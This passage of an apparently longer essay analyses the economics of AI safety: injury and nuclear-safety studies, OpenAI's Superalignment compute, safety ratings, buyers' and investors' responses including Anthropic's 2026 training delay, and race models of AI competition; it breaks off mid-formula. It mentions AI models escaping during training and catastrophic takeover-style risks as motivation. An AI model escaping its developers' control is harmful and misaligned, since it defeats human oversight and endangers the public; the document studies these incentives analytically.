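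In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) directly studied how a shortage of money affects injuries, using data on 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a typical variation in the sample, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Debt in later years did not predict injuries in earlier ones, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

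Badly run companies might still have both more debt and more injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut let American companies bring home foreign profits cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008 the credit crisis hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due at the time.
- Swings in the oil price changed the cash available to oil producers, including for their workplaces in other industries.

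Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces affected by three events with similar unaffected ones. Their estimates imply that a typical increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil comparison is the weakest because it rests on 150 workplaces at 19 companies. But the three events mostly affected different companies, so a hidden factor is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all of them.

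An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. They also found that a company's market value was about 6% lower when its injury rate was higher by a typical amount. If injuries caused even part of that difference, some of the cuts were bad for shareholders too.

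These effects are modest, and they concern falls, sprains and cuts more than explosions. A low injury rate can even hide a company's risk of disaster. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and Cohn and Wardlaw note that the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed cost-cutting. In 1999, almost six years before the explosion, BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, and it asked for another 25% cut for 2005, according to the board's final report. Workers died in smaller accidents at Texas City in those years, but managers were reassured by the refinery's low rate of personal injuries, which was a poor measure of the condition of its pipes and tanks. BP had already seen at Lima how much neglected maintenance could cost.

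### Why nuclear plants did not get worse

Pressure for profit does not always reduce safety. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Regulated prices had covered the utilities' costs, but the new owners kept whatever they saved, so some policymakers expected them to neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the sold reactors, before and after the sales, with reactors that stayed under price regulation, and found that safety had if anything improved. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell, even though the plants generated more electricity.

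Hausman attributes this to the cost of a shutdown. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money when it stops. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $40 more than its running costs on each megawatt-hour, a day's shutdown costs nearly $1 million. Regulated utilities had less reason to avoid shutdowns, because their prices were tied to their costs. A competitive owner had a strong incentive to reduce the hours lost to poor maintenance.

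The improvement is uncertain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in method and data and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). The sales may have done little for safety, but this evidence doesn't suggest that they harmed it.

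Hausman's explanation also depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep running an unsafe reactor that had not yet failed. She warns that owners do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, and that an owner whose plant is about to close might skip repairs because it has few future profits to protect. Her data cover fires and other events much less serious than a meltdown, and can't measure the chance of a meltdown directly.

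The nuclear result and the injury studies can be reconciled, because in both, companies took better care when carelessness had early and visible consequences for them. An AI company faces a similar consequence when it halts a training run after an incident, as OpenAI did in July 2026. But OpenAI chose that halt itself, and a company under pressure could choose a shorter one.

### OpenAI's 20% and xAI's safety team

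In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. The amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. Fortune's sources said executives still turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind".

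The story fits the capability trap. A product team could say what it would do that month with more processors, whereas Superalignment was studying how to control systems that did not exist yet. OpenAI may also have decided that the research was not worth the computing power. Most of what we know comes from people who had reason to be unhappy. But a company that meant to keep its promise could have set the processors aside at the start, so that the team did not have to justify each request.

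xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a less clear example. In February 2026, during a wave of departures, a former employee told The Verge that safety there was "a dead org". Another said that Musk regarded safety as a kind of censorship. Two people who have left are limited evidence about a whole company. If they are right, xAI's safety work did not erode through many small decisions by people who valued it, because the man in charge did not want it.

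A company can continue safety work after closing its safety team. Anthropic says that all its key teams work on safety, and OpenAI moved its preparedness work into existing teams in 2026. There is a serious case for this arrangement, because people who build a system know its weaknesses and can fix them, while a separate department may write reports that nobody has to act on. A separate department is also easy to deprive of resources, as happened to Superalignment. Rasmussen observed that when regulators set goals instead of detailed rules, safety becomes part of ordinary operating decisions and the safety organisation merges with line management.

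The Lima refinery is good evidence for the idea. An equipment specialist, a maintenance trainer and an engineer started its programme without a mandate from senior management, and 80% of employees eventually took part. But reliable pumps also made the refinery more productive, so staff soon had a practical reason to continue. Work to prevent rare disasters does not raise productivity in this way, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that people with launch targets will neglect it.

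Companies could reasonably have product teams handle the faults that customers notice and that show up every week. For work on preventing disasters that may never happen, a separate team seems safer, provided that it has its own computing power and that the executives responsible for launches can't take that computing power back.

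## Can buyers and investors tell careful firms from careless ones, and do they pay for the difference?

A safety team with its own computing power is expensive, and a company can afford it more easily if careful work also brings in money. Customers might pay more for a safer model, or investors might pay more for shares in a company that is less likely to cause a disaster. Both would first have to know which companies are careful.

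In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show what can happen when sellers know about faults that buyers can't see. The same reasoning applies to AI services. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a careful service that costs 85 to supply, and 80 for a careless one that costs 70. If buyers can tell them apart, care is more profitable, because a careful company earns 15 on each sale and a careless one earns 10.

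Now suppose buyers can't tell them apart, but know that half of the companies are careful. They will pay any company 90, the average of 100 and 80. A careful company then earns 5 on each sale and a careless one earns 20. Any careful company can gain 15 a sale by becoming careless, because its costs fall and buyers don't notice. As more companies do this, average quality falls and buyers offer less. Once fewer than a quarter of the companies are careful, the price drops below 85 and those companies lose money on every sale. In the end only careless companies remain, each selling at 80 and earning 10 a sale. Each could have earned 15 if they had all been careful and able to prove it.

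An AI customer may never find out that a company is careless, whereas the buyer of a bad car usually finds out within a few months. A model that would do something disastrous once in a hundred million tasks looks like any other model in daily use. Safety of this kind is a hidden quality, which the buyer can't check even after using the product. Sometimes the seller doesn't know about the flaw either, which makes the problem worse. Customers do notice many other faults, such as when a model invents facts or deletes their files, so a company that wants to keep its customers has a good reason to fix those.

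### When a reputation is worth protecting

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in 1981 how repeat business can keep sellers honest. A company that secretly lowers its quality saves money now, but loses future profits if its customers find out. Care pays if

yearly saving from carelessness < extra chance of exposure × value of the business lost

The saving in the example is 15. The yearly chance of disaster used earlier was 5% for a careless company and 1% for a careful one, so carelessness adds 4 percentage points to the chance of exposure. To outweigh the saving, the business lost must be worth more than 15/0.04, or 375.

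The company in the example is worth less than that. If it makes one sale a year at a profit of 15, and a dollar next year is worth 10% less to it than a dollar now, all its future profits are worth about 150. To be worth 375, it would have to earn 37.5 a year by charging 122.5, but customers would pay only 100. Klein and Leffler concluded that a seller's price has to stay well above its costs for reputation to keep it honest. Competition that pushes prices down to costs therefore weakens the reason to be careful.

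A higher chance of exposure would make care worthwhile just as higher profits would. If outside testers, journalists or employees raised a careless firm's extra chance of being exposed from 4% to 10%, a business worth 150 would be just large enough for care to cover its cost.

Frontier AI companies have far more to lose. According to the German investment article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), Anthropic's market value was nearly $1.42 trillion at the end of November 2026. If exposure would destroy the whole company, avoiding an extra 4% chance of it each year would justify spending up to $57 billion a year on care. If exposure would destroy only a tenth of the company's value, the limit would be $5.7 billion a year, or about a third of its third-quarter revenue. Reputation could therefore support a good deal of safety spending.

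The same valuation gives the company a reason to hurry. If falling behind a rival would also destroy a tenth of its value, shareholders would lose from a precaution that removes the extra 4% chance of exposure but raises the chance of falling behind by more than 4 percentage points. They might reasonably fear the rival more, since the company can watch its rivals' releases but can't observe its own chance of disaster.

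A company exposed as careless also stands to lose more business if its customers already use a rival's service. In a survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 people who used AI chat services used at least two, and 52.9% used at least three. Such customers can leave easily after a scandal, but they can leave just as easily for a cheaper or more capable model, so no company can count on many years of profits from its present customers.

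### Signals that are hard to fake

A careful company can escape Akerlof's problem if it finds a credible signal, meaning a way to show it is careful that would cost a careless company too much to copy. In the earlier example, when every company is careless, each earns 10 a sale. Suppose a signal would persuade buyers to pay 100. A careful company would then earn 15 minus the cost of the signal, so it gains only if the signal costs less than 5. A careless company that copied the signal would earn 30 minus the cost, so it will copy unless that costs at least 20. A useful signal here therefore has to cost a careless company at least four times as much as a careful one.

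A system card does not clearly distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Running tests and writing up the results costs both about the same, and the careless company can choose easy tests. Reporting serious faults puts customers off, and a careless company probably has more of them to report, but it can avoid looking for them. System cards are more informative when outsiders have tested the same model before release and are free to disagree.

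Published safety policies are even easier to copy, because a company can make a promise now and change it later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

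These changes are defensible. The original pledges may have been unwise, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, and rewriting a pledge in public is more honest than ignoring it. But customers learn little from a promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes expensive, and a policy that managers could not overrule would be a better signal. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

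Delaying a model's release is harder to dismiss than a promise because it shows that managers are willing to give up money. But a delay costs a careless company about as much as a careful one, and customers can't see how the company uses the time. A company could also present a delay caused by technical problems as a safety precaution.

Tests by outsiders come closest to a credible signal, because a company needs good safeguards to do well in them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to pay to break each one's safeguards. The amounts differed very widely. A customer could not have learned this from the companies' policies, since all the leading companies say they take misuse seriously. But such a test covers only protection against misuse by customers,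 not whether a company controls its own models during training, which is where OpenAI's controls failed in July 2026.

### What the ratings measure

Few customers have time to read system cards and safety policies, so several organisations publish ratings. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A counts as 4 and an F as 0.

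| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

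"Existential safety" covers plans, research and internal controls for extreme risks from future systems. Every company received a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety. We would expect this pattern if companies found it easier to publish documents than to solve the underlying problem, though experts may also grade some areas more strictly than others.

The institute acknowledges the index's limits. The index depends mainly on what companies choose to disclose, so the experts often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. They also have to assume that official reports are true. The index leaves out some important practices, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because the evidence is rarely public. It may undervalue safety culture for the same reason.

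Some of the lowest grades may partly reflect companies' failure to answer the survey. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond, and responding is one of the 37 indicators. xAI, which had answered for earlier editions, fell from fourth place to seventh. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and change, so it can't monitor their use as a company running a closed service can. That explains some missing safeguards, but customers and the public still face any resulting risk.

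The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much a company discloses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

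The drop came partly from stricter indicators, but some companies also withdrew information. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training. It no longer did so in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

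The index included five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have no incentive to be highly transparent. This fits Akerlof's example, in which a company gains nothing from better quality unless buyers pay for it.

### Looking safe and being safe

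Rating companies on transparency can lead them to disclose more. In 2024, companies that took part in the transparency index published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which outsiders can use. But companies that prepared their own reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend a good deal on how much effort a company puts in. Two companies with the same practices could therefore get different scores because one has more staff to prepare its report.

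Ratings create the same problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described with bonuses. Suppose a company can spend $1 million either on documents that raise its rating or on better containment of its models during training, which outsiders never see. The documents would bring in $1.5 million of extra profit but barely reduce the risk of disaster, while the containment would reduce the risk a lot but bring in nothing. A company that cares about profit will choose the documents. If its safety budget is fixed, a more influential rating could even make the company less safe by drawing money away from containment.

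Ratings based on tests avoid some of this trouble, but the tests may measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. Many safety scores were closely correlated with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore raise its "safety" score by training a larger model, without any extra safety work, and advertise the gain as progress on safety.

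The higher score may still reflect a real benefit to the customer, since a more capable model often understands instructions better and makes fewer mistakes. But a careless company with more computing power would get the higher score too, so the score doesn't help a buyer find out which company takes more care. *Safetywashing* recommends measuring properties that can improve separately from general ability. Four sets of safety benchmarks contribute to the AI Safety Index's grade for current harms, so some of that grade could reflect how advanced a company's model is.

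### What customers say and what they pay for

Most Americans do not trust AI companies to be careful. In a February 2026 poll (Pew Research Center, 2026), 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, while 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. The figures were the same in August 2024. Yet according to the same report, about half of American adults now use chatbots, up substantially since 2024, and roughly a quarter use them every day.

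The security company F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) also found that people keep using chatbots despite their concerns. In its survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, 83.9% of active users were concerned about at least two problems with chatbots but still used them at least once a week. F-Secure sells protection against such problems, so it has a reason to emphasise concern. More than a third of users also said they rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident. Even ordinary accuracy, which customers could check, stays partly hidden from them because checking takes time.

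People who distrust the whole industry have no reason to prefer one company unless they think it is more trustworthy than the others. They may also find the product useful enough to accept the risk. Researchers have to offer people a choice between products to find out what they would pay for.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) did this with imaginary subscription plans. Each participant made six choices between two plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed at random in their monthly price and in three other ways: whether people read the customer's conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. In the standard analysis of such choices, a plan's appeal is

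appeal = value of its features − α × price + chance

where α is how strongly people dislike paying another dollar. Dividing the value of a feature by α turns it into dollars. If each extra dollar lowered a plan's appeal by 0.1, for example, and human reading lowered it by 1.12, then avoiding human reading would be worth $11.20 a month.

Participants would pay an estimated $11.20 a month to keep people from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. Price was the main reason for 38% of their choices. The amounts are substantial, but people might pay less for a real subscription than for a hypothetical one.

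The largest figure could be bad news for safety. Some customers would pay extra for a plan without human review, but that review can protect other people by catching misuse that a company's automatic systems miss.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the label's theoretical value, though people who used the AI's personalised service tended to bid too much. No certificate outside the laboratory can remove all uncertainty as this label did, and *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* suggests this as one reason why earlier studies found that people would pay less for privacy. The result supports Akerlof's account, since people paid for quality once they could be sure of it.

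Trust may bring in customers without raising the price they are willing to pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants said what they would pay for AI agents to take over various tasks. People who trusted AI more had higher odds of being willing to pay anything, by a factor of 1.52 for monthly payments. Among those willing to pay, trust was not significantly associated with the amount. The study measured trust in AI generally, and people who already like AI may both trust it and buy it. But if the pattern also applies to trust in a single company, a reputation for safety would increase revenue mostly by attracting more customers.

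These experiments concern benefits that go to the paying customer, whereas preventing a disaster benefits everyone, including people who paid nothing. In the earlier spending example, an extra $230 million a year cuts the expected social loss by $900 million. Suppose the loss would fall equally on 300 million people, all of them customers. If each paid 77 cents more a year, each would avoid an expected loss of $3. But a customer who refuses to pay saves 77 cents and reduces the $230 million safety budget by only that amount, so that customer's own risk hardly changes. Even perfectly informed customers may therefore not pay, so better ratings alone would not close the gap between private loss and social loss.

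### Businesses that buy AI

Business customers should be more demanding than individuals, because a fault in a model can drive away their own customers. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations gets the complaints, even if another company trained the model. The analyst Rolfes made a similar point about Anthropic in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, listing damage to businesses' trust as one way an AI agent's failure could hurt investors.

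Companies' disclosures are indirect evidence of what their customers ask for. In the transparency index, the three highest scores went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all of which sell mainly to businesses. The four companies with mainly business customers averaged around five times as many points as the others for disclosing the data, labour and computing power behind their models, according to Stanford CRFM. Business buyers may insist on such information before they sign a contract, but these companies may also have less to hide or use openness to compete with better-known rivals. Amazon, the fourth company that sells mainly to businesses, scored in the middle, so having business customers does not ensure a high score.

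Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out mathematically how much safety such customers would bring about. In his model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. The provider can improve the model's safety with additional training data, and each business can then add data of its own. The cost to a business of producing one unit of its product is

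a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data from the provider and k the amount from the business. The constant a is what a unit would cost if the model made no avoidable errors, and b is the extra cost from errors when safety data are scarce. A larger β means errors fall faster as the data grow. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because general data from the provider are less useful to a travel agency than its own.

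If safety data cost λ per item, and a small rise in unit costs lowers the business's profit by A times as much, the business chooses k to minimise Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β + λk. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k + n^ρ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

A business invests more in safety when errors are expensive or when its profits are sensitive to its costs. If the provider has already supplied as much safety as the business would choose, the business adds nothing.

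A business that makes fewer costly errors can sell more, and takes some of those sales from its competitors. The business counts this as a gain, but for the industry as a whole it is only a transfer. To maximise the whole industry's profit, the businesses would use a smaller value of A and invest less. How much less depends on the number of businesses, m, and on how easily customers swap one product for another, γ, which lies between 0 and 1. Tsoy's formulas imply that A is larger than the industry would choose by a factor of

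(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

With five businesses and γ = 0.5, the factor is 2.33. If β is 1, each business has a safety level about 53% above the one that would maximise industry profit. If we also count consumers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products, the best level in this example is slightly higher still. But stronger competition does not always make products safer. Tsoy finds that it also lowers the businesses' profits, which can reduce total investment in safety.

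Tsoy assumes that the provider, by contrast, pays nothing when an accident happens, and benefits from safety only because it can charge the businesses higher fees for a safer model. The two sides bargain over those fees, so each gets part of the value of the provider's safety work. If the provider gets half, charges a subscription and has ρ = 0.5, it supplies about a quarter of the safety data that would maximize industry profit, provided the businesses still add data themselves. The businesses then make up the difference, so the final products are just as safe, but making them safe costs more. The businesses would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but they negotiate separately.

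Tsoy's model gives a good reason to expect competing businesses to pay for everyday reliability, but it explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The businesses in it know how often errors happen and what they cost. A travel agency, for example, can count bad answers about cancellations and learn from them how much safety training is worth buying. It can't estimate in the same way whether its supplier's next AI model might escape during training, and most of the damage from an escape would fall on others. A provider that responded perfectly to its business customers could therefore build a very reliable assistant and still spend too little on preventing disasters.

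### What investors know

Investors have more money at stake than any customer and can pay analysts to study a company. In its prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, Anthropic says it believes that AI companies should build reliable and secure systems and that "the market will reward it". But according to Wang and Soni, Anthropic also acknowledges there that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. It calls safety work "resource-intensive" and says it has to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. The prospectus does not disclose how much goes to safety.

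The statements are compatible, since a company can believe in a future reward without having seen one yet. The statement of uncertainty is probably more informative, because a company selling shares wants to present its strategy as profitable. Safety is a large part of Anthropic's public image, so the company had good reason to point to higher prices or extra customers if it could show that safety work had produced them. The warning may also be partly routine, because companies list many risks to protect themselves from later lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert on share offerings who said such lists are often sprawling.

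Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought Anthropic had played down the danger of AI and its own willingness to accept real costs for safety in the filing, in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic expected at least some investors to dislike such spending. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose. Investors who disagree with its safety spending can sell their shares but can't easily change the spending, because by Mowshowitz's account the founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

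On 30 November 2026, its seventh day of public trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. The shares rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, and closed at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. This added roughly $190 billion to the company's value. If the delay had caused the rise, that would be remarkable evidence that investors reward caution.

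Other news makes that impossible to establish. The shares joined the MSCI Global Standard Indexes at the close of trading on the same day. Earlier in the month, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had explained that funds tracking an index have to buy the shares in it, which tends to push up the price. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations, and reports that the company would soon make an announcement about encryption. MarketBeat's automated news alert, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, listed an optimistic revenue estimate and the index purchases as good news for the shares, and the delay as bad news.

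The timing is a little more informative. The shares opened at $96.71, about 5% above the previous close. Shortly after 11 a.m. in New York they were up 7.83%, a gain that the news agency report *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (finanzen.ch, 2026) linked to the delay. About half of the day's rise came later, when the announcement was no longer new. Late buying for the index might explain some of it, but investors may also have needed a few hours to read the chief executive's long essay about the delay.

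The price had also been moving sharply before anyone announced a delay. It fell to $73.85 on 25 November, then rose 24% by the close on the 27th. It kept rising in the days after the announcement and reached $123.20 on 3 December, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*. Economists normally judge the effect of an announcement by subtracting the overall market's movement from the share's change that day, then comparing the result with the share's usual movements. This share had only six earlier trading days, some with larger price swings than the day of the announcement, so there was little basis for estimating its usual movements.

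The German article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) concludes that outsiders can't tell what drove the rise. The delay may have helped, had no effect, or kept the price from rising further. The day shows only that a safety delay need not make a company's shares collapse, at least when other news is good.

Even if the delay did help, investors may have liked it for reasons other than a lower risk of disaster. *Anthropic-Aktie* mentions the view that a company that puts safety before speed will be better placed with regulators. Investors might also have thought that only a company with a comfortable lead would choose to wait. A rival further behind could announce the same delay and see its shares fall.

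## Does competition push safety spending down?

Every AI company might prefer a slower and safer industry, and each might still lose by being the only careful one.

Suppose two companies are developing the same kind of AI system, and the first to finish wins a prize worth 100. Each can be careful or fast. Two equally fast companies each win half the time, as do two careful ones, but a fast company beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner causes a disaster 2% of the time and a fast winner 20% of the time. A disaster costs both companies the same amount, whoever causes it. Each company's expected payoff is

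chance of winning × 100 − chance of disaster × cost of disaster

If one company is careful and the other fast, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2%, or 16.4%.

| Company | Rival | Chance of disaster | Company's payoff if disaster costs it 60 | Company's payoff if disaster costs it 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 2% | 48.8 | 44 |
| Fast | Careful | 16.4% | 70.2 | 30.8 |
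| Careful | Fast | 16.4% | 10.2 | −29.2 |
| Fast | Fast | 20% | 38 | −10 |

When each company loses 60 in a disaster, each does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. So both are fast and get 38 each, although each would get 48.8 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

When each company loses 300 in a disaster, a company does better by being careful if its rival is careful too. If its rival is fast, it still does better by being fast, because it expects to lose 10 rather than the 29.2 it would expect to lose by being careful. The problem is now one of trust, which game theorists call a stag hunt. A company should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 59% likely to be careful.

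The game changes from one type to the other when each company's loss from a disaster reaches about 208. If the loss is above about 833, a company does better by being careful even when its rival is fast.

The result also depends on how much speed helps. If a fast company beat a careful one only 55% of the time, and a disaster meant a loss of 60, a company facing a careful rival would get 47.9 by racing and 48.8 by being equally careful.

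### What the race models assume

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed the same kind of game while working at OpenAI. Let p be the chance that the rival will be careful. A company should be careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a and b are its payoffs from being careful against a careful and a fast rival, and c and d are its payoffs from being fast against each. Care therefore becomes more attractive if trust rises, if mutual care pays more, if being the only careful company costs less, or if racing pays less, either alone or together.

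Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not be worth much, since later companies can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of a failure. They add that a real race has many rounds, so companies can build trust early and retaliate later.

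*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that can have more than two competitors. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with a probability equal to its chosen s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works safely, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works safely, so e measures how much it minds losing.

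Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

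This race is more dangerous when the two teams know their abilities. If each team learns only its own, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances with safety. If all abilities are public, the stronger team wins with a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so a smaller lead means less safety.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find, by contrast, that restraint is harder to sustain if each company can hide its progress for a while, because a company can build up a lead before its rival responds. In their model, two companies adjust their speed continuously, and both are in danger whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of a safety level that rises at a steady rate. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, only restraint is stable. In between, either can happen, much as in the two-company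 example.

The two models differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. If they see a strong rival, they know how much safety to give up, but they can't respond later if the rival breaks its word. AI companies do watch and respond to each other's releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to reality, at least for released AI models.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

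When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. As Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The two-company example shows the same incentive when the loss from a disaster is 300. If both companies move fast, each expects to lose 10, but a company that dropped out while the other kept racing would expect to lose 60.

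The number of companies also determines whether extra resources help. Below the critical number, giving every company more makes AGI safer, and above it more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked a similar question about the price of computing power. In their model, a company divides its computing power between performance and safety, and its level of safety is

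A × (safety computing)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

A and α describe how productive safety work is, and θ describes how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Performance grows with the computing spent on it, raised to the power β. For identical companies, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, this threshold is 1. Doubling the computing spent on both safety and performance then lowers the level of safety by about 16% if θ is 1.5, and raises it by about 19% if θ is 0.5.

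Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidising a company that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, because it can intensify the race. A subsidy large enough to put one company so far ahead that its rivals can't catch up makes a disaster less likely, because that company can then be careful without losing its lead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the largest estimate of the harm from racing. In this estimate, three racing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the speed limit that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. If only one followed it, its rivals would slow down only partially, and much of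 the benefit would be lost.

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. We therefore can't learn from the model whether competition makes real companies move that fast.

None of these models implies that competition reduces every kind of safety spending. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of ordinary accident, because that work also improves the product, but to neglect research on catastrophes. Tsoy's model of business customers supports the claim about ordinary accidents.

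### The companies would suffer too

The obvious objection is that the people who run AI companies would also suffer in a catastrophe, so they already have a reason to be careful. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, works out when that reason is strong enough. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and q the chance that a newly built superintelligence causes one. If the rival holds back, a company that builds anyway expects (1 − q)W − qD, compared with nothing if it holds back too. Holding back is better when

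q > W/(W + D)

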